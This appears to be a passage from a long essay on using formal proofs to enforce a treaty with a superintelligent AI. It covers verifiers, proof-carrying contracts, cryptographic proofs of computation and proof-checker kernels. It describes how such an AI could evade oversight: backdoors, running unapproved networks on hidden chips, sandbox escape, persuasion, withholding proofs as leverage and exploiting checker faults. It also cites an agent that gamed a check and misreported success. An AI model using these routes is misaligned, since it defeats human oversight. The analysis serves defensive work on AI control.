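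The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large. Language models are transformers, which have a more complicated design. The benchmark for image-classifying transformers used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and its designers had cut these to two or three layers. The test was whether the network's answer could change if each colour value in a given picture changed by up to 1/255 of its range.

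Most questions in the competition similarly concerned inputs close to a given example, while a treaty term must hold for all inputs. The cersyve benchmark comes closer to this by testing whether a safety condition is invariant over the whole range of states in a control task. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the states have two to six dimensions.

An AI could train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes the network less accurate. The competition included classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. One classifier was right on 83.5 per cent of the test pictures, and α,β-CROWN proved that it stayed right under changes of up to 2/255 for 66 per cent of the test pictures. For a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Across six such classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent of 60,000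 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

The verifiers can also be wrong. A verifier that reports a violation supplies an input that anyone can try, but the competition doesn't require a proof when a verifier reports that a property holds. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner did so once and an early prototype 955 times. The runner-up, vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Still, the humans in a treaty shouldn't have to rely on a verifier's track record. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

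Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results, so a property can hold for the mathematical network and fail on the machine. A network's proof would have to allow for rounding, just as the allocator's proof had to allow for numbers that wrap around.

### Language models and probabilities

A language model is even harder to verify because its input is text. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every input. A proof about all inputs is practical only if a formula can describe their structure, as it might for a form with fixed fields.

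One shortcut would be to limit how sharply the network's output can respond to a change in its input. But estimates of this sensitivity overstate it more with every layer. A network that met the limit would also be unable to switch its attention sharply from one word to another, which it needs to do to carry out an algorithm.

Some researchers have turned to probabilities instead. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method that works on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in the competition. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The method explores these continuations and keeps lower and upper bounds on the probability of a harmful response. For example, if the explored responses have a total probability of 90 per cent, including 2 percentage points for harmful ones, the true probability of harm is between 2 and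 12 per cent, because the unexplored 10 per cent could all be harmful. The bounds tighten as the search continues and are valid whenever the user stops it. The paper tests the method on leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for very rare harmful outputs.

Parties to a treaty could use such bounds to compare models or decide which ones need closer inspection. But the bounds offer little protection against a backdoor, because a response's probability depends on the prompt. The bound could be close to zero for every prompt people think of and close to one for a prompt that contains the secret trigger.

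### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A proof can be much shorter if its author understands how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks gave the right answer 99.92 per cent of the time.

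By studying the weights, they found that a network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it, then copies the number with the most attention. They also proved that a network is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers, so the proof doesn't need to cover all 16,777,216 possible sequences one by one.

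| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this kind, and a record of running that program on the specific network. This would suit a treaty well, because the humans could check the theorem once and then run the program themselves on every new version of the network.

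But the shorter proofs guarantee less. An explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and since the proof doesn't establish how these combine, its bound must allow for the worst case. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, and the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

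Even 95.3 per cent is far too low for a treaty, because it leaves about 787,000 sequences on which the network might do anything, and a backdoor needs only one. The guarantee would have to hold in every case that the treaty term covers.

Later researchers have extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers the way a clock adds hours. It explains one layer as approximating an integral, in order to bound the layer's behaviour from its weights without running it on every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine operations such as the rotations of a solid. Its explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple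 an explanation is.

According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand. A superintelligence could presumably write them instead, but it might be unable to do anything about the irregularities. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, even an honest AI with a safe network might have no proof short enough to check.

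For now, this approach could work in a treaty only for small components with numerical inputs, such as the network that requests chips. Even there, an engineer could get the same guarantee more easily by adding a line of ordinary code that reduces any request above 12 to 12.

### Replacing the network with ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro want to go much further and replace the whole network. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn. Training can improve a network through many small adjustments to its weights, but a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed gradually in this way. Once training has found a good algorithm, they say, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. They compare this to a physicist who can't inspect her own brain but can write down the law that describes how objects fall.

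They suggest two ways to get the code. An AI could write down what it knows, but they worry that only a human-level AI could do this, by which point it might be too late. Or a second AI could study the first one's weights and translate them into code. They hope that mechanistic interpretability will eventually automate this. To test it, they propose training a network on lists sorted by a known algorithm, such as Quicksort, and checking whether a tool can recover the algorithm from the weights.

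This is a forecast, and the results so far are very modest. In 2024, Michaud, Tegmark and others reported a method for automatically producing Python code from tiny recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. It recovered working code for 32 of 62 simple tasks. The network that finds the largest of four numbers was significantly bigger than those networks, and it had only 8,300 weights. Nobody has extracted the abilities of a large language model as ordinary code.

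AI systems are much better at writing new software together with its proof, as Philipp's agents did. But people already knew how to describe what that software should do. Much of what a language model has learned, such as how to translate a joke, has no such description.

Replacement suits a treaty well because the translation doesn't have to be accurate. The proof covers the new code, which is the code that runs, so if the translator misunderstands the network, the AI may lose some abilities but the proof still protects the humans. The new code can also be easier to verify. Proving the accuracy of the network that finds the largest of four numbers took 102 strategies and a careful study of its weights, while a program that simply compares the numbers is easy to prove correct on every input.

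The translation must also produce something simpler than the network. A program that lists a trillion weights and multiplies them is ordinary code, but it's no easier to reason about than the network. We don't know whether a superintelligence's abilities have a simpler form. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but they acknowledge that learned systems translate languages and generate images better than anything people know how to program.

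Converting only part of the AI would still help the treaty. The AI could keep its network for planning and writing, and use ordinary code to allocate chips, send messages and install updates. If the network can't bypass this code, proofs about it could cover the first three terms in the earlier table, on chips, recipients and changes to the AI's code.

### Requiring a proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, presents a design of this kind. An AI agent can act only by requesting a tool, such as one that books hotels or sends documents. Each request must include a proof that the action complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock controls the tools and carries out an action only after checking that its proof is valid. The proof doesn't refer to the network's weights or reasoning.

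In this design, a contract specifies the possible states of the records and a condition *C* that they must satisfy at every moment. It also lists the tools and what the agent can see, and it includes a controller that acts between the agent's requests. Each tool comes with a model *D*, where *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) means that using the tool with input *i* in state *s* might lead to state *s′*, during the action or at its end. When a request arrives, the Airlock works out the proof obligation:

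For every state *s* that satisfies *C* and matches what the agent can see, *D* allows at least one *s′*, and every *s′* it allows satisfies *C*.

Necula and Lee's generator did something similar for a whole program, but here the agent can see the result of each action before choosing the next. The Airlock doesn't have to determine by itself whether an action is safe, so *C* can be any precise condition, even one that no algorithm can decide in general.

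In the travel contract described earlier, a travel agency's agent has to arrange three nights away and a visa for a family, spending at most 2,000 euros and using only hotels rated 7 or higher. It first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. No rating is on record, so there is no valid proof and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then has the hotel rated and gets a 5. It asks for another rating and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer.

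The agent next books a night at the Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros. For another booking at *m* euros, it must prove that

900 + *m* ≤ 2,000,

since the tool's model treats *m* as the most the hotel can charge, including fees. The agent can prove this if *m* is at most 1,100. The family only had to set a total, and the agent can divide it between the nights as it likes.

The appointed expert who rates the hotels could be a person, or an AI model with a fixed prompt. Keeping the first answer prevents the agent from asking again until it gets the rating it wants, but someone could still write a hotel description to impress the expert. A superintelligence would probably be very good at this. A treaty should therefore leave experts only the questions where humans could tolerate a wrong answer.

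Conditions may change while the agent is looking for a proof. The agent bases its proof on a numbered snapshot of the records, and the proof must cover everything the models allow to happen during a stated number of the controller's steps. If the proof arrives after those steps, the Airlock won't act on it, and the agent has to start again.

The design offers two guarantees. *Commitment* means that *C* holds from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. The argument resembles the one for the allocator, with *C* as the invariant. The controller starts the contract only in a state that satisfies *C*, and every later action preserves *C*. *Completion* means that the contract can end in only three ways. It may never start, it may be settled after the agent proves that it has reached the goal, or the controller may terminate it, for instance at the deadline.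 The definitions and proofs are available in Lean.

The contract can bind the human side too. Before work begins, the family deposits a 300-euro fee with the Airlock. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. In a treaty, the humans could deposit money or an access key that the AI would receive for completing an inspection. This could make the AI more willing to sign, since the humans couldn't back out afterwards. But this arrangement works only for things the Airlock can hold, so it couldn't secure a promise never to switch the AI off.

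### What the Airlock has to assume

These guarantees depend on a sound checker and an Airlock that works as described. The most demanding of the other assumptions are about the tools and the agent's isolation. None of the assumptions is about the agent's intentions.

The model of each tool must include everything that could happen while the tool is in use, including events that other people cause. If the model leaves out a charge that a hotel can add, the family could go over budget even though the agent has a valid proof. The payment company or the hotel may have to promise that this won't happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* therefore recommends listing every assumption with the party responsible for it. Developers could reuse a well-tested payment tool, with its model and proofs, in many contracts.

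Isolation means that the agent can affect the world only through requests that the Airlock approves. If the agent had its own access to a mailbox, it could delete or send messages while a tool was reading the mailbox, and the tool's model of the mailbox would be wrong. The agent therefore runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no network connection, except perhaps to the company that runs the AI model. If that company isn't allowed to see a protected file, the agent can't send it the file's contents.

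A superintelligence would be much harder to isolate than a travel agent. It might find a fault in the sandbox. It could also write to someone on the approved list and persuade him to rent 500 chips on its behalf, and the proof that the recipient was on the list would still be valid. To prevent this, the contract would have to include a model of how people respond to messages, a kind of world model that nobody knows how to build.

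The design is also untested. The paper proposing it does not measure how often agents can find the proofs in time, what this costs, or whether the contracts express what people want. It says that any test should count useful work as well as violations, because an Airlock that refuses everything would never break a contract.

This approach works for terms about identifiable actions, such as renting chips, sending messages or installing new code, as long as every such action goes through a tool. It can also enforce deadlines. It doesn't restrict what the AI thinks or plans inside the sandbox, and a proof that an action causes no serious harm would still need a definition of harm.

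### Proving which computation ran

The AI could also show the humans one network and run another. A *succinct proof* is a short piece of data showing that a long computation gave a certain result, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* explains how to turn a logical condition into arithmetic. A true statement gets 0 and a false one gets a positive value. "*a* = *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², "*A* and *B*" becomes the sum of their values, and "*A* or *B*" becomes the product. Since no value is negative, a sum is 0 only if both its parts are 0.

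A computation then becomes a table in which each step refers to an earlier one. This is the table for 2² = 4:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Earlier step used | none | 1 | 2 |

Each step must either have exponent 0 and result 1, or follow from the earlier step it names by keeping the same base, adding 1 to the exponent, and multiplying the result by the base. If every step passes, the whole condition equals 0.

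The prover encodes a long table as polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 3*x*² + 2*x*, and commits to them so that it can't change them later. Instead of reading the table, the checker tests the required equations at a random point. This works because two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, a false equation passes with a probability below 10⁻³².

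A neural network's calculations can be treated the same way. A neuron's rule *h* = max(0, *z*), for example, becomes *h*(*h* − *z*) = 0, with *h* ≥ 0 and *h* ≥ *z*. The AI would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and prove that the network with that fingerprint produced a given output. In a *zero-knowledge* version, the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

Producing the proof takes most of the computation. A model that uses each of its trillion weights once per token does a trillion multiplications per token, and the proof has to account for all of them. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion parameters would take up to 19 hours on the same equipment.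 Newer methods and more hardware should reduce this, but proving every output of a busy AI would still be very expensive.

The humans could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of outputs, chosen after the AI had committed to them all. If 1 per cent of the outputs came from a different network, a sample of 500 would miss them all less than 1 per cent of the time. But the sample would probably miss a single such output among a million, and one might be enough to do great harm. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is running, takes much less computation but requires the humans to trust the chip.

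Succinct proofs are also less certain than the formal proofs that a kernel checks. There are proofs of false statements that the verifier would accept, and security depends on the assumption that finding one takes an infeasible amount of computation. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that no intelligence can prove a falsehood therefore doesn't apply. A superintelligence might find such proofs with a faster method than any cryptographer knows.

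Even a perfect proof of this kind would only show that the declared network had run faithfully. Suppose the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example required one for every loan decision. If a customer used the secret key to get a loan, the bank would still receive a valid proof that its classifier had approved the application, because the backdoor is part of the declared network.

This makes succinct proofs most useful for the term that forbids the AI from changing its own code without the humans' key. The humans could refuse any output that didn't come from an approved set of weights. If someone had already proved a property of those weights, the fingerprint would also show that the property applied to the network that produced the output. But a succinct proof can't show that nothing else was running. The AI could use the approved network for everything it sends to the humans and run a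 different one on chips they don't know about.

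## Getting the proof, and what it means if none arrives

A treaty can require a proof only if someone can produce one. For decades, the main objection to verified software was that hardly anyone could afford it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this more to the labour of writing proofs by hand than to any weakness in the theory.

### From seL4 to xv6

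The usual measure of that labour is seL4, an operating-system kernel. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its proof in 2009, it had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took roughly 2 person-years to build and 20 to verify. Each line of C therefore needed about 23 lines of proof, and one person could verify about 435 lines of C in a year.

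In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report a similar project done with AI agents. They verified xv6, a Unix-style kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building their method from scratch. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 per line of the kernel, probably in part because it follows the processor in fine detail. It also covers power failures during an operation.

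Rocq checked the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read it. But they planned it in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V standards organization's formal model of the processor. A treaty proof would also rely on a formal processor model.

One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only reply with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so a system that never replied would also satisfy it. They haven't yet proved any liveness properties, such as that the system eventually replies. They also haven't yet proved that one program can't learn another's data, which a treaty term about a protected file would require.

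### Specifications generated from the source

In February 2026, Theorem's *lf-lean* described another large saving. Theorem, a company that develops AI for software verification, had AI models translate the 1,276 statements of a programming textbook from Rocq into Lean and prove that each translation was equivalent to the original. The models did 1,237 (97 per cent) without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and held up the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

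Every translation has to meet the same requirement, that the new version mean the same as the old one, so people only had to define "mean the same" once. A program called rocq-dove could then read each original and generate the theorem that the AI had to prove, which saved people from writing 1,276 specifications.

Two types of data are equivalent if every value of one can be converted into the other and back without changing. This test doesn't work for statements, because Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so any two true statements would pass. For example, "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". Rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond. It also has to prevent an AI from choosing definitions that contradict the source's assumptions, because from a contradiction the AI could prove any translation correct.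 For example, if the source assumes certain facts about the real numbers without defining them, the AI could define the real numbers as an empty set.

Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.5 person-years to write the proofs, and claims a speed-up of more than 350 times. This rough estimate uses the median rate from earlier projects, 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. Theorem says it applied this rate to 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years. The published 2.5 is much closer to what the rate gives for the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements. The 15-hour figure also excludes the time spent building rocq-dove, and the models had probably seen the textbook in training.

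In a treaty, this method would work well for updates. Suppose the humans have accepted the repaired chip allocator and the AI wants to install a faster one. The specification could be that the new allocator grants and refuses exactly the same requests as the old one, and a program could generate this specification from the old code. But the method can't supply a specification for the first allocator, and any mistake in that allocator would carry over to all its successors.

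### Cryptographic code in daily use

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, worked on production cryptographic software written in Rust. A tool translates the Rust into Lean, people write the specification, and people and AI provers look for the proof, which Lean's kernel checks. The team applied this to eight targets. For one, they proved that a routine's 13 arithmetic operations never overflow and that its result matches the mathematical definition.

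The AI provers contributed little to these results. One of them, Aleph, had reportedly solved 99.4 per cent of a benchmark based on the Putnam mathematics competition, but it completed only two theorems in this project. Both were about a 16-line function that picks the smallest of several limits, and each established that the result never exceeds a particular limit. Four more theorems about the same function were still unproved when the paper appeared in May.

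The provers were good at splitting a problem into cases and proving simple inequalities. People still wrote the specifications, found the loop invariants, proved the harder algebraic identities and chose what to assume about outside components. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that two theorems are a small sample.

They also had to rewrite some of the code, because the translation tools couldn't handle all of Rust. They describe the rewritten code as equivalent to the original, but the proof covers only the rewritten version. Under a treaty, the AI would have to run the version it had proved.

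Later results suggest that provers improved quickly. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had reported proofs of all 1,325 theorems in a benchmark of 1,007 Rust programs from programming contests. But contest programs are small, and the benchmark came with specifications that experts had reviewed.

### Larger programs

Anthropic and Theorem have since applied AI provers to 123 open-source libraries in a project called OSS-Verify. Instead of writing specifications, they used the libraries' existing fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues explain that a Claude agent had to prove that each test would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A typical proof had about 600,000 lines. When the agent found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the repaired version. The project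 uncovered hundreds of bugs.

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz test usually calls the library in only one way. Their example is a library that reads data in pieces. It should limit each read to the number of bytes remaining, but by mistake it uses the total number. The fuzz test reads only once, so it never fails, and the proof that it never fails is valid. But if a user has 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues propose replacing these tests with programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls, though the proofs would be harder.

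In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified the code that encrypts messages in Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines of Lean and says it rests on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

But the proof covers only a library. It assumes that the low-level cryptography works, and it wouldn't reveal whether someone had altered the Signal app to copy messages before encrypting them. The result shows that such a proof can be produced quickly, but not that it is cheap, because Google hasn't disclosed the cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

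AI provers have gone further in mathematics. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude turned the 129-page proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, a job Anthropic had expected to take years. The theorem itself fits on one line. If *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*.

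Defining what it means for Signal to be secure takes thousands of lines, which describe the protocol's guarantees, the attacker's powers and the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as writing that most of their effort went "not into proofs but into specifications". Metz makes a related point, that mathematicians settled their rules centuries ago while software is much messier. Programs, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, also keep changing, so Signal's next version will need another proof.

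### Why a proof may not arrive

Suppose the humans have written a specification and the AI replies that it can't find a proof. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Why no proof arrived | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|
| The program can break the term | an example of a run that breaks it |
| No program can meet the specification | a proof of this |
| The program keeps the term, but the chosen logic can't prove it | a proof in a stronger logic, or a redesigned program |
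| A proof exists but would cost too much to find or write out | more computing power, or a redesigned program |
| The AI has a proof, or could easily find one, and is holding it back | a proof found by somebody else |

All five look the same from the outside. The humans can't judge how hard the AI tried, for the same reason they can't read its code.

The third explanation follows from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, can't prove its own consistency. Suppose the AI's allocator included a background task that worked through every possible proof in the logic and granted 10,001 chips if it found a proof that 0 = 1. If the logic is consistent, the task never finds one and the allocator stays within the cap. But a proof that the allocator stays within the cap would also show that the logic is consistent,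 so there can't be such a proof in that logic. There could be one in a stronger logic, but the humans would have to trust its extra axioms.

No honest AI needs an allocator like that, and deleting the background task would solve the problem. A more realistic excuse for a missing proof is that it would be too long. Gross and colleagues suspected that even a safe neural network might have no short proof of safety.

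The humans can't get round this by setting a deadline after which they conclude that no proof exists. If they had a formula for calculating the maximum length of a statement's shortest proof from the length of the statement, they could solve the halting problem. When a program halts, a record of its run proves that it does, so they could check every possible proof up to the maximum length. If none showed that the program halts, it never would. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, there is no such formula.

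Redesigning the program is often the best answer. In the benchmark *Vero* (2026), AI agents free to write their own code sometimes avoided a hard-to-verify algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specification. For the chip cap, the AI can add a run-time check like the one in the repaired allocator. The same works for any treaty term that the program can test before it acts, such as a list of permitted recipients. The program may reject some useful tasks, but it is hard to believe an AI that claims it can't write *any* program that provably keeps such a term.

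No such test exists for serious harm or truthful reporting. For these terms, the humans can learn very little about the AI from the lack of a proof.

Some excuses for a missing proof can be checked. *Vero* accepts formal proofs that nothing can meet a specification, so an agent can prove that the specification is impossible instead of only claiming it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) explains that some provers also try to disprove whatever they have failed to prove. DeepMind's researchers put two old bugs back into Signal's code, and ETV Bharat reports that AlphaProof Code proved both faulty versions insecure, which is much more informative than failing to prove them secure. For the chip cap, a disproof is a list of requests that takes the allocator over the limit, and anyone can test it on a copy of the allocator that has no access to real chips.

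A treaty could therefore require the AI to prove any claim that a term is impossible to meet. But an AI that knows its program is unsafe won't volunteer a disproof, and nobody can check the claim that a proof would take too long. The humans could ask other AIs to look for the proof. If a weaker AI found one, the humans would know that the superintelligence had lied or hadn't tried hard, but they would learn little if the weaker AI failed.

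People can also mistake a missing proof for a finished one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a coding agent that got round a weak check and then reported success. This is another reason for the treaty to define "proved" as accepted by a named checker.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Since the humans can't tell why a proof is missing, the treaty needs a rule for what happens next. Under "no proof, no run", the program stays off until the AI proves that the program keeps the term. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan follows this rule. Under "run unless shown unsafe", the program runs until someone shows that it can break the term. Many countries apply the stricter rule to new medicines and the looser one to most other goods.

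| | The program is safe but has no proof | The program is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| No proof, no run | The AI can't use it, and the humans lose whatever good it would have done | It stays off |
| Run unless shown unsafe | Everyone gets the benefit | It runs, and the humans suffer the harm until someone finds the fault |

The rule "no proof, no run" puts most of the work on the AI, which is better than people at finding proofs and can change the program. "Run unless shown unsafe" requires people to find a fault that a more capable AI may have hidden. Undetectable backdoors show that this can be infeasible even when they can inspect every weight. The first rule also gives the AI a reason to write simple code. Under the second, it only has to avoid being caught, so it gains from writing code that nobody can analyse.

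Whether an unproved program is worth running depends on the probability *p* that it is unsafe. If a safe program would bring a benefit *B* and an unsafe one would do harm *H*, running it is worthwhile on average only if

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, *p* has to be below about 0.1 per cent.

A missing proof also becomes stronger evidence that a program is unsafe as provers improve. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are safe, and an AI submits every proof it can find. If proofs take so much work that it can prove only 10 per cent of the safe programs, 910 programs remain unproved and 11 per cent of those are unsafe. If it can prove 95 per cent of the safe ones, only 145 remain and 69 per cent are unsafe. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why a missing proof meant almost nothing when a kernel took 20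 person-years to verify, and would mean much more from a superintelligence. The inference is strongest for terms like the chip cap, where the AI could redesign the program to make it provable.

The stricter rule can still hurt the humans. Suppose the AI runs a city's water supply, discovers that attackers can break into the control software, and offers a repair without a proof because there is no time to find one. Refusing the repair might be more dangerous than accepting it. But if the humans make an exception for emergencies, the AI has a reason to wait for an emergency or cause one. It could also hold back a proof that the humans badly need until they agree to a higher chip cap.

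The humans can prepare for this by having the AI deliver a simple backup program, with its proof, before the AI takes over the water supply. If an update arrives without a proof, they can switch to the backup while the AI keeps looking for one. The backup might waste water or need more staff, but refusing the update would do much less harm with it in place. It would have to be built from separate code, since a copy of the old control software would let in the same attackers.

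## Checking a proof that comes from a stronger mind

Suppose the AI delivers a proof that its allocator never exceeds the cap. The humans can't follow the proof, so they rely on a program to check it, and the AI may understand that program better than its developers do. A mathematician's honest mistake is unlikely to trigger a fault in the checker, but a superintelligence that wanted a false statement accepted would look for such a fault and build its proof around it.

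### What a kernel does

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer could check it. The author wrote out the whole proof, and the program only had to check that every step followed a few fixed rules. This approach gave the de Bruijn criterion its name. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that a proof assistant meets the criterion by storing the proof object, the complete record of low-level steps, so that an independent program can check it later. A person or an AI usually writes a much shorter script, with commands such as "simplify this", and the independent program ignores that script.

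In Lean and Rocq, as in Automath, checking a proof means working out types. A type is a kind of thing, such as "whole number". Each statement is also a type, and its proofs are the things of that type. A proof of "if *A* then *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*.

For example, Appel and colleagues show how to prove "if *A* then *C*" from a proof *p* of "if *A* then *B*" and a proof *q* of "if *B* then *C*". The proof object is a function that takes any proof *a* of *A* and returns *q*(*p*(*a*)). The kernel works from the inside out:

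| Expression | What the kernel checks | Type |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | nothing, since *a* is the function's input | *A* |
| *p*(*a*) | *p* needs a proof of *A*, and *a* is one | *B* |
| *q*(*p*(*a*)) | *q* needs a proof of *B*, and *p*(*a*) is one | *C* |
| the whole function | it takes a proof of *A* and returns a proof of *C* | if *A* then *C* |

Finally, the kernel compares the last type with the statement the author claims to have proved. If the author had written *q*(*a*) instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because *q* takes a proof of *B* and *a* is a proof of *A*.

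A real kernel also has harder jobs. It may have to do a calculation to check that two types match, as when one step needs a fact about 1,000 and the previous step supplies the same fact about 10,000 − 9,000. It also has to check the definition of every new type of data, because a badly formed definition can lead to a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Most of the faults found in Lean's kernel in 2026 were in these harder jobs.

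### The LCF design

Proof objects take up a lot of memory. Robin Milner had this problem in 1972 with his proof assistant Stanford LCF, which ran on a computer that could address little more than 1 megabyte. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he kept the theorems and threw away the proofs.

This was safe because the program treated "theorem" as a protected type of data. Only a few trusted functions could create a theorem, and each applied one axiom or rule of the logic. One function takes the theorems "if *A* then *B*" and "*A*" and returns the theorem "*B*". A search tool can call these functions in any order and may be full of mistakes, but the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem any other way. Isabelle follows this design.

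Paulson, who created Isabelle, describes LCF as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. A sceptic has to trust the LCF kernel, since it doesn't produce a certificate to check elsewhere. This matters little to mathematicians who write their own proofs. But to verify the AI's proof this way, the humans would have to run its script, a program written by the party they distrust, inside the software that is supposed to check the proof. A proof object is only data, so they can give it to as many checkers as they like. Some LCF-style assistants can also record proof objects, so a treaty could still use those assistants.

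### How small a checker can be

Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker. The recipient of a program had to trust nearly 2,700 lines. About 800 were the checker, written in C, and the other 1,865 were the safety specification, almost four-fifths of which described the processor. The checker had no code for reading text, because the sender supplied the proof as a ready-made data structure. It used no software libraries and was small enough that someone who distrusted the compiler could inspect it in machine language.

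Lean's logic has more features, so its checkers are longer. Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, has under 5,000 lines. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security fault for every 3,000 lines. At that rate Nanoda would have one or two. The comparison is crude, but by August 2026 people and AIs had found at least three in Nanoda.

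Extra features are risky even when the developers are careful. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its whole release history. The developers of Lean 4 extended the kernel, partly to make it faster. They added arithmetic on very large numbers, a direct way to pick a component out of a record, and nested data types, such as a tree in which each node contains a list of smaller trees. These changes introduced some soundness bugs. Two of the three features were also involved in the most serious fault of July 2026.

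### Is this a proof, and of what?

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Robert Pollack divided the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions, whether it is really a proof and what it proves. People can use a checker to answer the first, but they have to answer the second by reading the statement and every definition it uses, as they would for any specification.

A dishonest author can attack either answer. He could add an axiom that makes everything provable, or change how the software displays formulas, so that a harmless-looking statement has a different meaning underneath. Paulson imagined a contractor who hides shortcuts in a verified operating system by tampering with the display, but in 2022 he thought that designing proof assistants to resist such people "smacks of paranoia". Lean's documentation now classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious by default.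 It describes four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the editor's marks that the kernel has accepted the proof | mistakes and gaps in the proof itself | unfinished proofs in the files it relies on |
| List the axioms the proof uses | unfinished proofs and added axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | code that slips a theorem past the kernel |
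| Run the stored proofs through the kernel again | theorems that the kernel never checked | malformed files, or code that changes what the statement means |
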